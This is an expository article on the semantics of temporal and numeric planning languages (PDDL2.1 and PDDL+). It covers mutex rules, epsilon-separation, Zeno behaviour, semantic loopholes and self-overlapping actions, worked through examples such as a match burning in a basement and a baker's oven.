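# Zeno behaviour and semantic loopholes in temporal and numeric planning models

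## What is in a temporal, numeric or hybrid planning model?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds courses of action by computation. Someone writes a model that specifies which facts can hold, which actions exist, and what each action needs and changes. They also specify a starting situation and a goal. A program called a planner then searches for a plan, which consists of actions that lead from the start to the goal. Another program, the plan validator, checks a finished plan against the model.

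Most researchers write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. Early PDDL plans were plain sequences of actions, with no clock. Maria Fox and Derek Long extended the language twice. PDDL2.1, built for the planning competition of 2002, added numeric quantities and actions that take time; PDDL+ added change that the world makes by itself. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, defined the first extension, and Fox and Long (2011), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, the second. (The year 2011 belongs to the online copies; the journal versions date from 2003 and 2006.)

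### States, actions and numbers

In the simplest models, a state is a set of true facts, and anything outside the set counts as false. An action has a precondition, which the current state must satisfy, and effects, which add facts to the state or delete them. The modeller writes each action once, with blanks for objects, as in "drive [vehicle] from [place] to [place]". Filling the blanks with objects (the truck, Rome, Paris) gives a *ground* action, and plans consist of ground actions. A goal is a condition on the final state.

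PDDL2.1 extends the state to three parts: the time, the set of true facts, and a list of real numbers, one for each quantity in the model. Conditions may compare these numbers, and effects may assign, increase, decrease or scale them. In one of Fox and Long's examples, a truck starts in Rome with a fuel level of 100, and the drive to Paris requires 35. The condition 100 ≥ 35 holds, so the action can go ahead. It lowers the fuel level to 65 and raises the total fuel used from 0 to 35. In the formal rules, fuel is just a named number, so the tank has a maximum only if the modeller writes one into a condition.

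### A match in a dark basement

An action with a start, an end and a duration is a *durative action*. Fox and Long illustrate it with a person who stands in a dark basement, holds a match and wants a coin that lies on the floor. Picking up the coin is an ordinary instantaneous action, but it needs light. Burning the match takes time, and its definition amounts to this:

```
burnMatch (match m, place l)      0 < duration < 5
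  needed at the start:   holding m;  being at l
  changed at the start:  m burns and is no longer held;
                         if l was dark, l becomes light
  changed at the end:    m stops burning;
                         if l was dark at the start, l is dark again
```

A plan in PDDL2.1 is a list of ground actions with time stamps, and durative actions also carry their duration in square brackets:

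```
1.0: (burnMatch match basement) [4.0]
2.0: (pickUp basement coin)
```

The match burns from 1 to 5, so discrete change occurs at three moments. Each of these moments, together with the changes that occur then, is a *happening*.

| Time | Change | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (initial state) | dark, match in hand, coin on floor |
| 1 | match starts to burn | light, match burning, coin on floor |
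| 2 | coin picked up | light, match burning, coin in hand |
| 5 | match goes out | dark, coin in hand |

The person has the coin at time 2, but the list continues to time 5 because a PDDL2.1 plan is valid only if every action that starts also ends within the plan. Fox and Long imposed this rule because the end of an action might undo something the plan had achieved. The goal here doesn't depend on the match burning out, and at least one planner of the period did stop as soon as it had reached its goals.

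In the last line of the action, whether the basement goes dark at time 5 depends on whether it was dark at time 1, but the state just before time 5 doesn't record that. Fox and Long therefore have the start of the action set a private "memory" fact, which no other action can read or change, and have the end of the action check it.

### Cutting a durative action into instants

PDDL2.1 handles duration by splitting each durative action into two instantaneous actions, one for its start and one for its end, each with its own conditions and effects. Planning researchers call these *snap actions*, for example in *Efficient Temporal Piecewise-Linear Numeric Planning with Lazy Consistency Checking* (2021). The split lets a planner nest and overlap actions, which the basement problem requires because the coin must be picked up while the match burns.

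What remains is the *invariant*, a condition that must hold while the action runs. The match has none, so a better example is Fox and Long's action for loading a truck with a crane. It lasts 5 time units, and the truck must stay at the loading place throughout. To check this, Fox and Long insert extra actions that have the invariant as their precondition and no effects. If a durative action starts at t and lasts d, and if t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of all happenings in the plan, then a check goes in at

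(tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁) / 2  for every i with t ≤ tᵢ < t + d.

Suppose loading runs from 1 to 6 and another action happens at 3. The happenings are at 1, 3 and 6, and the checks are at 2 and 4.5. One check per gap is enough because nothing changes between happenings in a model without continuous change. If the action at 3 drives the truck away, the check at 4.5 fails and the plan is invalid. Fox and Long call the translated plan the *induced simple plan*. It is a list of timed instantaneous actions, which include those in the original plan, the starts and ends of durative actions, and the added checks. The original plan is valid exactly when this list runs from the initial state without a failed precondition or a conflict and finishes in a state that satisfies the goal.

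Invariants are checked only between happenings, so each one covers an interval that is open at both ends. This was a deliberate choice. The open left end lets an action establish its own invariant. For example, a water-heating action requires the pan to be heating throughout, and the start of the action makes this true. The open right end lets the truck pull away at the instant loading finishes. A modeller who wants the truck to wait can repeat the condition as an "at end" condition, and then the drive must begin strictly later.

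In this part of the language, numeric effects also occur only at the start or end of a durative action, so a battery that really charges gradually jumps to its new level in the model. Fox and Long recommend the conservative convention of subtracting consumption at the start and adding production at the end. Suppose a rover has 20 units of energy, a recharge delivers 30 units between times 1 and 11, and the rover digs at time 5. The modelled level is still 20 at that point, so a dig that uses 15 units is possible but one that uses 25 is not, although the real battery would hold about 32. The language does not enforce this convention, so a modeller can legally add the 30 units at the start of the recharge, which lets the rover use energy it has not yet received.

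### Two changes at one instant

Several snap actions may share a time stamp, so the language needs a rule for when this is allowed. Fox and Long's rule is *no moving targets*: no action may use a value at the moment another action updates it. Two instantaneous actions that break this rule, or otherwise interfere, are *mutex* (mutually exclusive). In the formal version, Pre(a) is the set of facts that the precondition of action a mentions, and Add(a) and Del(a) are the sets of facts that a makes true and false. W(a) is the set of quantities that a writes, R(a) is the set it reads, and W⁺(a) is the set it writes by an increase or a decrease. Actions a and b may occur together only if all of the following hold.

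| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| Pre(a) ∩ (Add(b) ∪ Del(b)) = ∅, and the same with a and b exchanged | neither changes a fact that the other tests |
| Add(a) ∩ Del(b) = Add(b) ∩ Del(a) = ∅ | neither deletes what the other adds |
| W(a) ∩ R(b) = R(a) ∩ W(b) = ∅ | neither writes a number that the other reads |
| W(a) ∩ W(b) ⊆ W⁺(a) ∪ W⁺(b) | both may write the same number only by adding or subtracting |

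Two pumps can thus each add 5 litres to a tank at the same instant, since a tank holding 10 litres ends up with 20 in either order. An increase of 5 and an assignment of 0 leave 0 or 5, depending on which comes first. Read literally, the union in the last row would allow this pair, because it is satisfied when just one of the two updates is an increase or decrease. But Fox and Long's explanation requires both updates to be additive, and only that reading makes the result independent of the order.

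Under the rule, the coin can be picked up at any time strictly between 1 and 5. Lighting the match at 1 makes the basement light, and picking up the coin requires light, so the two are mutex and cannot happen at the same time. The pick-up also cannot coincide with the match going out at 5. PDDL2.1 requires a non-zero gap between mutex changes, and how small a planner may make that gap matters a good deal.

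The conditions rule out some pairs of actions that could safely happen together. Suppose one action needs *p or q*, and another needs *p* and deletes it. In a state where both facts hold, the deletion cannot hurt the first action, because *q* is still there, but the two actions are still mutex. Fox and Long accepted this strictness to keep the test fast. Comparing lists of facts takes polynomial time, whereas deciding which interactions are harmless seems to require trying every order of conditions and effects.

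### Processes, events and the overflowing bath

In PDDL2.1, every change comes from an action the planner chose. Durative actions can have continuous effects, so a plane's fuel can fall steadily during a flight, but the change still begins and ends with the planner's action. PDDL+ adds two constructs for changes that happen outside the planner's actions. A *process* changes numbers continuously while its condition holds, and if several processes act on one quantity, their rates add up. An *event* is an instantaneous change, written like an action, that happens as soon as its condition becomes true.

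*Validating Plans with Exogenous Events* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) gives the example of a bath. Its "flood" event occurs when the volume of water is at least the bath's capacity and water is still flowing. The event makes the floor wet and sets the flow to zero. If the bath holds 100 litres and starts empty, and the plan's only action is to open a tap at time 1, with water flowing at 10 litres a minute, a filling process raises the volume to 100 litres at time 11 and the flood event occurs. The plan lists only the tap action, because PDDL+ plans don't include processes or events, and whoever checks the plan has to work those out.

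The planner chooses its actions; it has no say over events. It can keep the floor dry by closing the tap before 11, and it can flood the room on purpose by waiting. It cannot postpone the flood, nor get in ahead of it by closing the tap at exactly 11, because PDDL+ admits no action while the condition of any event is true. The event goes first and the tap closes over a wet floor. Events also follow their causes with no gap at all. Howey and colleagues explain the difference by what the gap between mutex actions stands for, namely the reaction time of whoever carries out the plan, and water running over a rim needs no reaction time. (The flood switches off its own condition by setting the flow to zero. When an event may fire a second time is a more delicate matter.)

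In 2006, Fox and Long gave these constructs an exact meaning by translating PDDL+ models into *hybrid automata*, which engineers already used to model systems such as a digital controller attached to a chemical plant. A hybrid automaton is a graph whose nodes are modes. While the system stays in a mode, its numbers change according to that mode's differential equations. An edge is an instantaneous jump to another mode, with a condition on when it may occur and a rule for resetting the numbers. In the translation, every possible set of true facts becomes a mode, processes supply the equations, and actions and events become jumps. Henzinger's theory of these automata doesn't include jumps that *must* happen, so Fox and Long add a clock called time-slip. It runs whenever the condition of some event is true, but every mode requires it to read zero, so time cannot pass until the event has occurred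 or its condition is no longer true. A plan is valid if, for every ordering of actions with the same time stamp, the automaton has a run that contains the planned actions at their times and any forced events.

Batusov and Soutchanski (2021), in *A Logical Semantics for PDDL+*, reach much the same reading through logic. They treat events as "natural actions", which occur as early as they can, and do not let the planner act between two events at the same instant. PDDL+ still allows durative actions, as shorthand for two actions plus an event and a process.

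### Valid, intended, executable

Back in the basement, a planner could also return this:

```
1.000: (burnMatch match basement) [0.002]
1.001: (pickUp basement coin)
```

The plan is valid under Fox and Long's definitions. The match action's duration of 0.002 lies between 0 and 5, the pick-up falls strictly between the action's start and end, neither of which is mutex with anything at its own instant, and the person finishes with the coin. If the time unit is a second, the person strikes a match, finds a coin by its light and puts the match out within two thousandths of a second.

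Three separate questions apply to such a plan. Is it *valid*, meaning that it satisfies the formal rules of the model? Would the *author* of the model accept it as a solution to the problem they had in mind? Could anyone, or any machine, *execute* it? The short-lived match gets a yes to the first question and presumably a no to the other two. (Fox and Long also use the word "executable", but as a technical term for a plan whose conditions all hold when needed, whether or not it reaches the goal. That belongs to validity.)

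A valid plan may be what its author wants and still be impossible to execute as written. Fox and Long mention one that needs an action at time √2, which no clock can time exactly. In the truck-loading action, the crane must be holding the cargo at the end of loading. The start of the action makes the crane hold it, but holding is not an invariant, so a valid plan may have the crane put the cargo down halfway, do another job and pick it up again. Fox and Long point this out as useful flexibility. Somebody who copied the action to model the loading of a grand piano might see it as a mistake, and the formal text would not show which view the modeller held.

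A *semantic loophole* is a gap between what a model's formal rules permit and what its author meant, which a valid plan can exploit. PDDL's designers knowingly left room for such gaps. They followed McDermott's maxim of "physics, not advice", meaning that a model describes how the world behaves and leaves the search to the planner. The planner is therefore free to exploit any errors in the described physics. For instance, the water-heating action assigns the temperature only at its end, so the model is false if another action accesses the temperature in the meantime. Fox and Long considered forbidding such access but decided against it, because the same construct correctly describes a cheque that takes three days to clear while the account stays in use. The modeller must therefore prevent such access while the water heats.

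*Zeno behaviour* is an infinite number of discrete changes within a finite amount of time, as when changes follow one another after 1 second, then ½, then ¼, and never get past the 2-second mark. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes it as a by-product of abstraction that real physical systems do not show, so a real system could not execute such a run. Whether a plan that leads to one is valid is harder to settle, because a run that never gets past a certain moment has no later state in which to test the goal. A PDDL2.1 plan cannot produce Zeno behaviour because it is a finite list, and every discrete change in its execution comes from an entry on that list. In PDDL+, a one-line plan can trigger infinitely many events, and whether it does may depend only on whether time is treated as discrete or continuous. For example, *Compiling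 Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) presents a construction with an event that works as intended when time advances in fixed steps. In continuous time, the same event would fire immediately after each happening, infinitely often in a finite time.

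## What can a plan gain by separating actions by a tiny gap?

PDDL2.1 doesn't allow two mutex changes at the same instant, but the gap between them can be arbitrarily small. In the basement, the person has to light the match before picking up the coin, but the definitions set no minimum time between the two actions.

Fox and Long justify the gap by the limits of the *executive*, their term for whoever or whatever carries out the plan, such as a person with a watch or a robot's control program. No executive can measure time exactly, so none can start two independent actions at precisely the same moment. If the lighting and the pick-up both had the time stamp 1, either might happen slightly before the other, and the plan would work in only one of the two orders. Fox and Long therefore require a precondition to hold for some time immediately before the action, so a fact that becomes true only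 at the instant of the action does not satisfy it.

Fox and Long illustrate the danger of exact timing with an old puzzle about a bowl of soup. Lifting either side alone spills the soup, but lifting both together is safe. Murray Shanahan had modelled this in a logic of events with a rule that cancels the spill when the two lifts happen at exactly the same time. Fox and Long object that a plan can then spill the soup by lifting the two sides a tiny moment apart, although a real bowl would hardly tilt in that time. In their own version, each lift starts a tilt that takes time to complete, and the soup spills only if the second lift comes too late to correct it.

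### Any gap, or a gap of a fixed size

The formal definitions of PDDL2.1 ask only for *non-zero separation*. If two mutex changes occur at times s and t, then |s − t| > 0 is enough. The stricter rule, *ε-separation*, fixes a positive number ε in advance and demands |s − t| ≥ ε. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) calls the first rule 0-separation and obtains it from the second by setting ε to zero. (The choice also affects how hard planning is computationally, once an action may overlap a copy of itself.)

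Since ε stands for the executive's reaction time, Howey and colleagues let it vary with the context. A person might need half a second between two movements, and an electronic switch a few microseconds. For the 2002 competition, however, Fox and Long took the number from their validator, which already needed a tolerance for comparing decimals. They used that tolerance as the minimum gap, on the grounds that a plan shouldn't rely on finer timing than the checks use. They set the value inside the validator and told planner developers informally what it was, but suggested that each modeller might be a better person to choose it.

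So ε was not part of the model, and a plan could be valid at one value of ε and invalid at another. Fox and Long also admit that "close enough to be simultaneous" is an awkward relation. At ε = 0.01, changes at 1.000 and 1.006 are too close to tell apart, as are changes at 1.006 and 1.012, but changes at 1.000 and 1.012 are not.

### Thousands of coins by the light of one match

Suppose the basement floor has thousands of coins on it. In Fox and Long's model, picking up one coin doesn't interfere with picking up another, because each pick-up changes only facts about its own coin. The person can collect every coin at time 2, with no gaps. A modeller who notices this might add a pocket, represented by a number "carried" that must be below 10,000 before each pick-up and that each pick-up raises by 1. Every pick-up now reads a number that the others change, so the pick-ups are all mutex with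 one another, as each already was with lighting the match and with the match going out.

This looks like a repair, but it only spreads the coins out a little. If k such actions have to fit into a window of length d, there is a gap before the first, a gap after the last and k − 1 gaps in between. They fit exactly when

(k + 1) ε ≤ d.

Fox and Long's match burns for less than 5 time units. To keep the numbers round, let it burn for exactly 5. At ε = 0.01 the formula gives k = 499, and the plan runs like this:

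```
1.00: (burnMatch match basement) [5.00]
1.01: (pickUp basement coin1)
1.02: (pickUp basement coin2)
 ...
5.99: (pickUp basement coin499)
```

At ε = 0.001, the person can pick up 4,999 coins with the same match. If the time unit is a second, they pick up a thousand coins a second, and the only limit on that rate is the value of ε chosen for the validator.

Non-zero separation removes even that limit. For any number of coins k, the planner can schedule the i-th pick-up at time 1 + 5i/(k + 1). A pocket that holds a million coins can then be filled by pick-ups about five millionths of a time unit apart. A valid plan exists for any finite number of coins, but each plan is a finite list of actions, so no plan collects infinitely many coins and this is not Zeno behaviour.

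The formula also implies that a single pick-up needs a window of at least 2ε. At ε = 0.01, a match that burns for 0.015 units is therefore too brief to use, although it would be long enough under non-zero separation. Raising ε to exclude plans that pack many actions into a short time can thus make a solvable problem unsolvable, even when a fast machine really could act within the window.

### Why there may be no shortest plan

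Modellers often ask the planner to minimise the *makespan*, the total time a plan takes. With a single coin, the plan is to light the match, wait for a gap g, pick up the coin, and wait another gap g until the match goes out, so the makespan is 2g. Under non-zero separation, the planner can always get a shorter valid plan by halving g, so there is no shortest plan. Under ε-separation, the minimum exists and equals 2ε, so at ε = 0.001 the match burns for two thousandths of a second.

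Fixed durations make this problem less alarming but don't remove it. Suppose a job of 3 units must finish before a job of 4 units can start on the same machine, and the end of the first is mutex with the start of the second. The plan then lasts 7 + g. Shrinking the gap g brings the length arbitrarily close to 7, but never to exactly 7. Few people would mind a schedule that is a millionth of a unit longer than this unreachable limit. The match example is worse because the plan's whole length consists of gaps.

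In the 2004 competition, some facts changed at preset times, as when a shop opens at nine, and a planner could reach a goal by waiting for the right moment. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011) counts such waiting towards the makespan, so that a planner doesn't wait millions of years to save one action. Even with this more careful definition, a plan still gets a better makespan by fitting its actions into as little time as possible.

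Optimal plans are harder to find when actions can be as short as ε. *COLIN* (2014), which describes a planner of that name for continuous linear change, compares its plans with optimal ones for a rover and an autonomous underwater vehicle, and both models allow such actions. The rover can recharge after using a negligible amount of power, and the underwater vehicle can re-establish its position after drifting slightly. Repeated recharges of this kind lead to states that look different but bring the rover no closer to its goal. An optimal search has to consider plans made almost entirely of these tiny actions, and there are far too many such plans. In the first underwater problem, COLIN found a plan with a makespan of 34.031. If ε is 0.001 and a gap of ε separates consecutive actions, about 17,000 actions of length ε fit in that time. The paper describes the problem as completely out of reach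 for optimal planning.

### Acting at the instant a condition lapses

Some plans gain by leaving no gap, because invariants don't cover the two endpoints of an action. For example, a truck can pull away just as loading finishes. The start of the drive deletes the fact that the truck is at the loading place, but the end of the loading requires only that the crane holds the cargo, so the two changes are not mutex. If loading runs from 1 to 6, the drive can begin at exactly 6. With an extra "at end" condition that the truck is at the loading place, the drive has to wait until 6.01 when ε is 0.01.

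The same freedom exists at the other end. If the pick-up has a duration of 5 and light is its invariant, the person can start lifting at the instant the match starts to burn and finish at the instant it goes out, so the lift fits within a match that burns for 5 units. If light is also an "at start" condition, the lift must begin strictly after the match is lit. It then outlasts the match, however small the gap, so no plan exists. A modeller could easily regard the two versions as the same action.

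It is unclear whether anybody could carry out the first version, since it depends on two coincidences. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues had studied this kind of problem for *robust automata*. A robust automaton accepts a run only if every run within some positive distance of it, forming a "tube" around it, is also acceptable. Fox and Long thought this could lead to a definition of validity that allows for imprecise clocks, but checking tubes is intractable, so they settled for ε-separation.

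ε-separation rejects plans that rely on making mutex changes in very quick succession, whereas Henzinger's condition rejects plans that rely on perfect timing, and a plan can have either fault without the other. The truck that leaves at exactly 6 relies on perfect timing. If the drive starts at 5.999, the truck moves during loading and the plan fails, so no tube surrounds the plan and a robust automaton would reject it. ε-separation accepts it because the two changes are not mutex. A plan that spreads a million coin pick-ups evenly over the 4 units that a match burns relies on speed. Each pick-up can move by a millionth of a unit in either direction without meeting its neighbour, so a narrow tube exists, but ε-separation at 0.01 rejects the plan because the pick-ups are too close together.

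### An egg in nearly boiling water

In an example from Fox and Long, the gap is an unwanted side effect. A cook wants to put an egg into water that is already hot, say at 90 degrees, and then bring the water to the boil. The planner can choose how long to heat, but the modelled temperature jumps only when a heating action ends, so the planner has to split the heating into two actions for the cook to add the egg at 90 degrees.

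Let the water start at 20 degrees and warm by 10 degrees a minute, and let the egg require a temperature between 90 and 95. At ε = 0.01 this plan works:

```
1.00: (heat-water pan) [7.00]
8.01: (add-egg pan)
8.02: (heat-water pan) [1.00]
```

The first heating ends at 8 and sets the temperature to 90. Adding the egg reads the temperature, so it is mutex with that change and has to wait. The second heating supplies the last 10 degrees. Together the two heatings last 8 minutes, the same as one uninterrupted heating, but the cook turns the heat off before adding the egg and on again afterwards. The pan loses no heat in between because the model ignores cooling.

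With more heatings, the model can follow the rising temperature in smaller steps. Fox and Long regard such a sequence as an approximation to continuous change, but with 800 heatings of 0.01 minutes each, the 799 gaps add 7.99 minutes, and the pan is off the heat for almost half the time.

The outdated temperature during heating is a loophole here too. If the second heating begins at 8.01 and the cook adds the egg at 8.90, real water would be at 98.9 degrees, but the modelled temperature is still 90, so the egg's condition holds.

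PDDL2.1's continuous effects remove both problems. A single heating action runs from time 1 to time 9, the temperature rises throughout, and the cook adds the egg at exactly time 8. No gap is necessary because the water reaches 90 gradually, with no instantaneous change to its temperature at that moment.

### What short intervals are good for

A ban on fitting actions into short windows would defeat much of the purpose of durative actions. The basement problem has what William Cushing and colleagues named *required concurrency* in 2007, meaning that every plan that solves it has actions that overlap. A planner that only places actions end to end cannot solve such a problem.

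The competition benchmark MatchCellar has the same structure, since people must do work while matches burn. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* compares planners on 20 instances of it. Two temporal planners, ARIES and TFLAP, solved all 20, while OPTIC solved 9 and NextFLAP solved 2. ENHSP, a PDDL+ planner given a translated version of the problem, solved 12 with one search method and 7 with another. Required concurrency is therefore still difficult for some planners, even in a problem that is short to describe.

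Modellers also create short intervals on purpose. Fox, Long and Halsey (2004), in *An Investigation into the Expressive Power of PDDL2.1*, maintain that the language can model many features that critics believed to be beyond it. One device is the *clip*, a very short auxiliary durative action that straddles the point where two other actions should meet. Suppose action B has to start as soon as action A ends, and these two changes are mutex. The start of the clip makes a private fact true and its end makes it false. A can end, and B can start, only while that fact holds, and the clip can end only after B has started. If the clip starts at s and lasts D, while A ends at a and B starts at b, then

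s + ε ≤ a,  a + ε ≤ b,  b + ε ≤ s + D.

When D = 3ε, the only solution has B follow A after a gap of exactly ε. A planner that treats the clip as an ordinary action therefore enforces a rule that PDDL2.1 cannot express directly.

The weakness of this construction is that the modeller has to write D as a number, while the validator sets ε. A clip of 0.03 fits exactly at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001, the gap between A and B can be anything from 0.001 to 0.028. At ε = 0.02, the three inequalities need a clip of at least 0.06, so the problem becomes unsolvable.

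### Smith's spacecraft

David Smith of NASA's Ames Research Center thought that modellers shouldn't need such devices. *The Case for Durative Actions* (Smith 2011, again dated by the online copy), a commentary on PDDL2.1, describes a spacecraft that turns to point an instrument at a target. Thrusters fire briefly to start the turn, the craft coasts for several minutes, and the thrusters fire again to stop it. Only the firings use propellant, occupy the controller and make the craft vibrate. A PDDL2.1 action can have effects only at its start and end, so the obvious model blocks the controller for the whole turn and takes all the propellant at the beginning.

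Fox and Long split the turn into three sub-actions, "start-turn", "coast" and "stop-turn", which run inside a wrapper action. The wrapper can't end without a fact that "stop-turn" sets. "Stop-turn" has an invariant that only the end of "coast" makes true, and "coast" depends on "start-turn" in the same way. "Start-turn" depends on the start of the wrapper. All three also require the craft to be turning, which is true only while the wrapper runs. A plan that includes the turn must therefore include all three sub-actions, in order, within the wrapper.

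Smith objects that the agent may not control the pieces separately, because turning could be a single built-in command, and that the model has no explicit rule that the three pieces belong to the same turn. A planner could try to use the "start-turn" from an earlier turn, but that turn would then need one from a turn before it, and so on, so showing that this never works takes an induction. Smith also objects that the gap rule distorts the model by making "stop-turn" set its completion fact at its start, before it has stopped anything, because setting it at the end would be mutex with the end of the wrapper.

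The coast's duration causes a further problem. Smith sets it to the duration of the turn minus that of the two firings, which leaves no slack. Suppose the turn takes 300 seconds and each firing takes 5, so the coast takes 290. The three sub-actions can follow one another without gaps because the links between them are invariants. But the wrapper tests the amount of propellant at its start, and "start-turn" reduces that amount at its own start. Under PDDL2.1's rules the test and the reduction are mutex, so the first firing has to begin slightly after the wrapper. At ε = 0.01 the last sub-action ends at 300.01 seconds, but the craft stops turning at 300, so the invariant fails. Taken literally, the model has no valid plan unless somebody shortens the coast to 289.99 seconds or removes the propellant test from the wrapper.

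Smith would rather let an action have conditions and effects at any chosen point, such as "the controller is busy from 5 seconds before the end". Fox and Long had decided against this because they thought it would complicate the language without letting it express anything new. Both sides can be right, because the sub-actions show that PDDL2.1 can express the turn with one adjustment, and also how easily an expert can be off by one ε. Smith holds that "All modelling is cheating", and so readily concedes that a durative action with hidden inner workings is a kind of cheating.

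### Several actions at one instant

Fahiem Bacchus's planner TLPlan and McDermott's planner OPTOP don't require a gap. They allow several actions to happen at the same time point and still have an order. The person can light the match, pick up the coin and pocket it, all at time 1, with each action applied to the state left by the previous one. Fox and Long found this counter-intuitive and, more importantly, useless as an instruction, since no executive can perform actions both simultaneously and in a fixed order. Howey and colleagues allow events, but not actions, to occur in sequence at a single instant.

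Ramirez, Scala and colleagues (2017), in *Numerical Integration and Dynamic Discretization in Heuristic Search Planning over Hybrid Domains*, defend ordered actions. Their planner, FS+, accepts any finite sequence of instantaneous actions at one happening, whether or not the actions interfere. They give the example of a network of valves in a rocket engine. If the planner can set the valves one after another in no time, the modeller writes a few actions per valve. Otherwise the model might need one action for every combination of positions, and ten valves with two positions have 1,024 of those. (PDDL2.1 already permits valve actions that don't interfere to share a time stamp, so the saving matters only when they do.)

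This design requires care with the states between simultaneous actions. PDDL2.1 checks invariants halfway between happenings, so if it allowed ordered actions at one instant, a truck could leave and return during loading without failing any check. FS+ requires its global constraints to hold after every action. In discretised PDDL+, where time advances in steps of δ, any events that an action triggers occur before the next action at that step, so a modeller can write an event that detects the truck leaving.

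A modeller can also restore the mutex rule by hand. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* does so with three "locks" for each fact or number in the model:

| To do this at a time step | no earlier action at the step may have |
|---|---|
| read a value | assigned or increased it |
| assign a value | read, assigned or increased it |
| increase a value | read or assigned it |

Each action closes the locks for what it did, and an event opens them all when time advances. Two increases can still occur in the same step, as in PDDL2.1. For any valid temporal plan without self-overlap, there is some δ small enough for the translated model to reproduce it.

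The match burns for 5 units in the first column of results, while in the second the planner may put it out early. All pick-ups are mutually exclusive, and the pocket is as large as necessary.

| Rule | Coins in 5 units | Shortest plan for one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero separation | any finite number | none exists |
| ε-separation, ε = 0.01 | 499 | 0.02 |
| Ordered actions at one instant, δ = 1 | any finite number | 1 |
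| The same with locks, δ = 1 | 4 | 2 |

Ordering the actions restores a shortest plan by letting the person pick up every coin in zero time. The locks act like ε-separation with ε = δ, so a smaller time step allows the coin pickups again, and at δ = 0.01 the plan again includes 499 of them.

### Giving an action the time it needs

None of these rules specifies how long it takes to pick up a coin. ε comes closest, but setting it to 1 second would require a gap of at least 1 second between the actions in every mutex pair in the model, whether the pair involves a hand or an electronic switch. It would still require no gap between actions that aren't mutex.

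The direct remedy is to make the pick-up a durative action that lasts 1 second, needs light at its start and throughout, and occupies the person's hand from start to finish. Each pick-up must then start at least ε after the match is lit or the hand is released, so n pick-ups need n(1 + ε) seconds. Four pick-ups fit into the 5 seconds that the match burns. Five would take exactly 5 seconds without the gaps, so they do not fit with any positive ε. To allow the fifth, a modeller has to let the match burn slightly longer or shorten the pick-up slightly.

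If actions must stay instantaneous, Ramirez and colleagues suggest a "cool down" period, which a process can time. A number "rest" grows by 1 every second, and each pick-up requires it to be at least 1 and resets it to 0. If "rest" is already at 1 when the match starts to burn, this version does allow five coins, at 1.01, 2.01, 3.01, 4.01 and 5.01, because the timer only measures the time between pick-ups and the last one still takes no time.

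Actions with a flexible duration need a lower bound as well as an upper one. Fox and Long's match has to burn for more than 0 and less than 5, so the lower limit excludes almost nothing. If they had required at least 1 second, the match that burns for two thousandths of a second would be invalid under every rule in the table. For the rover, a minimum recharging time would rule out the endless tiny recharges that overwhelm an optimal search. FS+ has a general setting for the minimum length of the intervals between happenings, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that setting it to zero makes plans of infinite length possible.

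## What happens when an action overlaps another copy of itself?

A baker has one oven and several identical pieces of dough. The model records dough and bread as numbers, so the oven is the only object in the action:

```
bake (oven o)               duration = 40
  needed at the start:      dough is at least 1
  changed at the start:     dough falls by 1
  changed at the end:       bread rises by 1
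```

With two pieces of dough, a planner could return this plan:

```
1.00: (bake oven) [40.00]
6.00: (bake oven) [40.00]
```

Between minutes 6 and 41, two copies of the same ground action are running. This is *self-overlap*. Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2020), in *Decidability and Complexity of Action-Based Temporal Planning over Dense Time*, define it by the times in the plan. Two entries for the same ground action, with start times tᵢ and tⱼ, overlap if

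tᵢ ≤ tⱼ ≤ tᵢ + dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the duration of the entry that starts at tᵢ. Equality is enough, so a second bake that started at exactly 41 would also count.

The definition covers only copies of the same *ground* action. If the modeller had named the loaves, the plan would contain "bake loaf1 oven" and "bake loaf2 oven", which are different ground actions, so the same baking would involve no self-overlap. A ban on self-overlap therefore doesn't stop a plan from using one machine for two jobs at once. Fox and Long's truck-loading action requires the crane to be empty at the start, but none of its effects makes the crane stop being empty. One crane can therefore load a piano and a crate at the same time, even if self-overlap is banned.

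### What the definitions permit

Fox and Long translate a plan into its induced simple plan without comparing entries for the same action. Many actions rule out self-overlap through their own conditions and effects. Lighting a match requires holding it, and the person no longer holds it once it burns. Driving from Rome requires being in Rome, which the start of the drive makes false. The bake action doesn't rule out self-overlap, because a second piece of dough satisfies its condition as well as the first did. In *Complexity of Concurrent Temporal Planning*, Rintanen (2011, first published in 2007) remarks that the definition of the language leaves it unclear whether an action may overlap itself. The definitions don't forbid it, but they give strange results when it happens.

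One source of trouble is that a happening is a *set* of action names, and a set cannot contain the same name twice. Let the baking time be anything from 30 to 50 minutes, and consider plans with two bakes:

| The two bakes | Dough used | Bread made |
|---|---|---|
| start at 1.00 and 1.01, both last 40 | 2 | 2 |
| both start at 1.00, both last 40 | 1 | 1 |
| both start at 1.00, last 40 and 41 | 1 | 2, or the plan is invalid |

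In the middle row, the two starts merge into one, as do the two ends, so the second line of the plan has no effect. The last row depends on whether a start's name includes its duration, which is arguable from the definitions. If it does, the two starts are different, and both read and write the amount of dough, so they are mutex and the plan is invalid. If it does not, the starts merge but the ends, at 41 and 42, remain separate, and the baker gets two loaves from one piece of dough.

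Continuous effects have a similar problem. Suppose two copies of Fox and Long's continuous heating action run on one pan, from 1 to 8 and from 2 to 8. (They must end together because the pan stops heating when either one ends, which would break the other's invariant.) For each interval, the definitions collect the active continuous effects into a set. Both copies contribute the same expression, so between 2 and 8 the water warms at the rate of a single copy. Fox and Long surely didn't intend this as a general rule. Read literally, the definitions would also merge the effects of two separate burners if the modeller had written them with the same expression.

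Gigante and colleagues avoid the repeated line by defining a plan as a set of (action, start time, duration) triples, so a plan cannot contain exact duplicates.

Another difficulty is that when copies start at different times, their starts and ends can sometimes be paired in more than one way. Suppose bakes start at minutes 1 and 6, and bakes end at minutes 41 and 46. Either both lasted 40 minutes, or one lasted 45 and the other 35, and both pairings respect the limits of 30 and 50. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) notes that the induced simple plan has lost the link between the start and the end of a durative action. The original plan still has it, because each line gives a duration, but the state at minute 30 contains only amounts of dough and bread. This does no harm for the plain bake action, because both pairings use the same dough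 and make the same bread, and an invariant would have to hold from 1 to 46 in either case.

### Separate memories for separate copies

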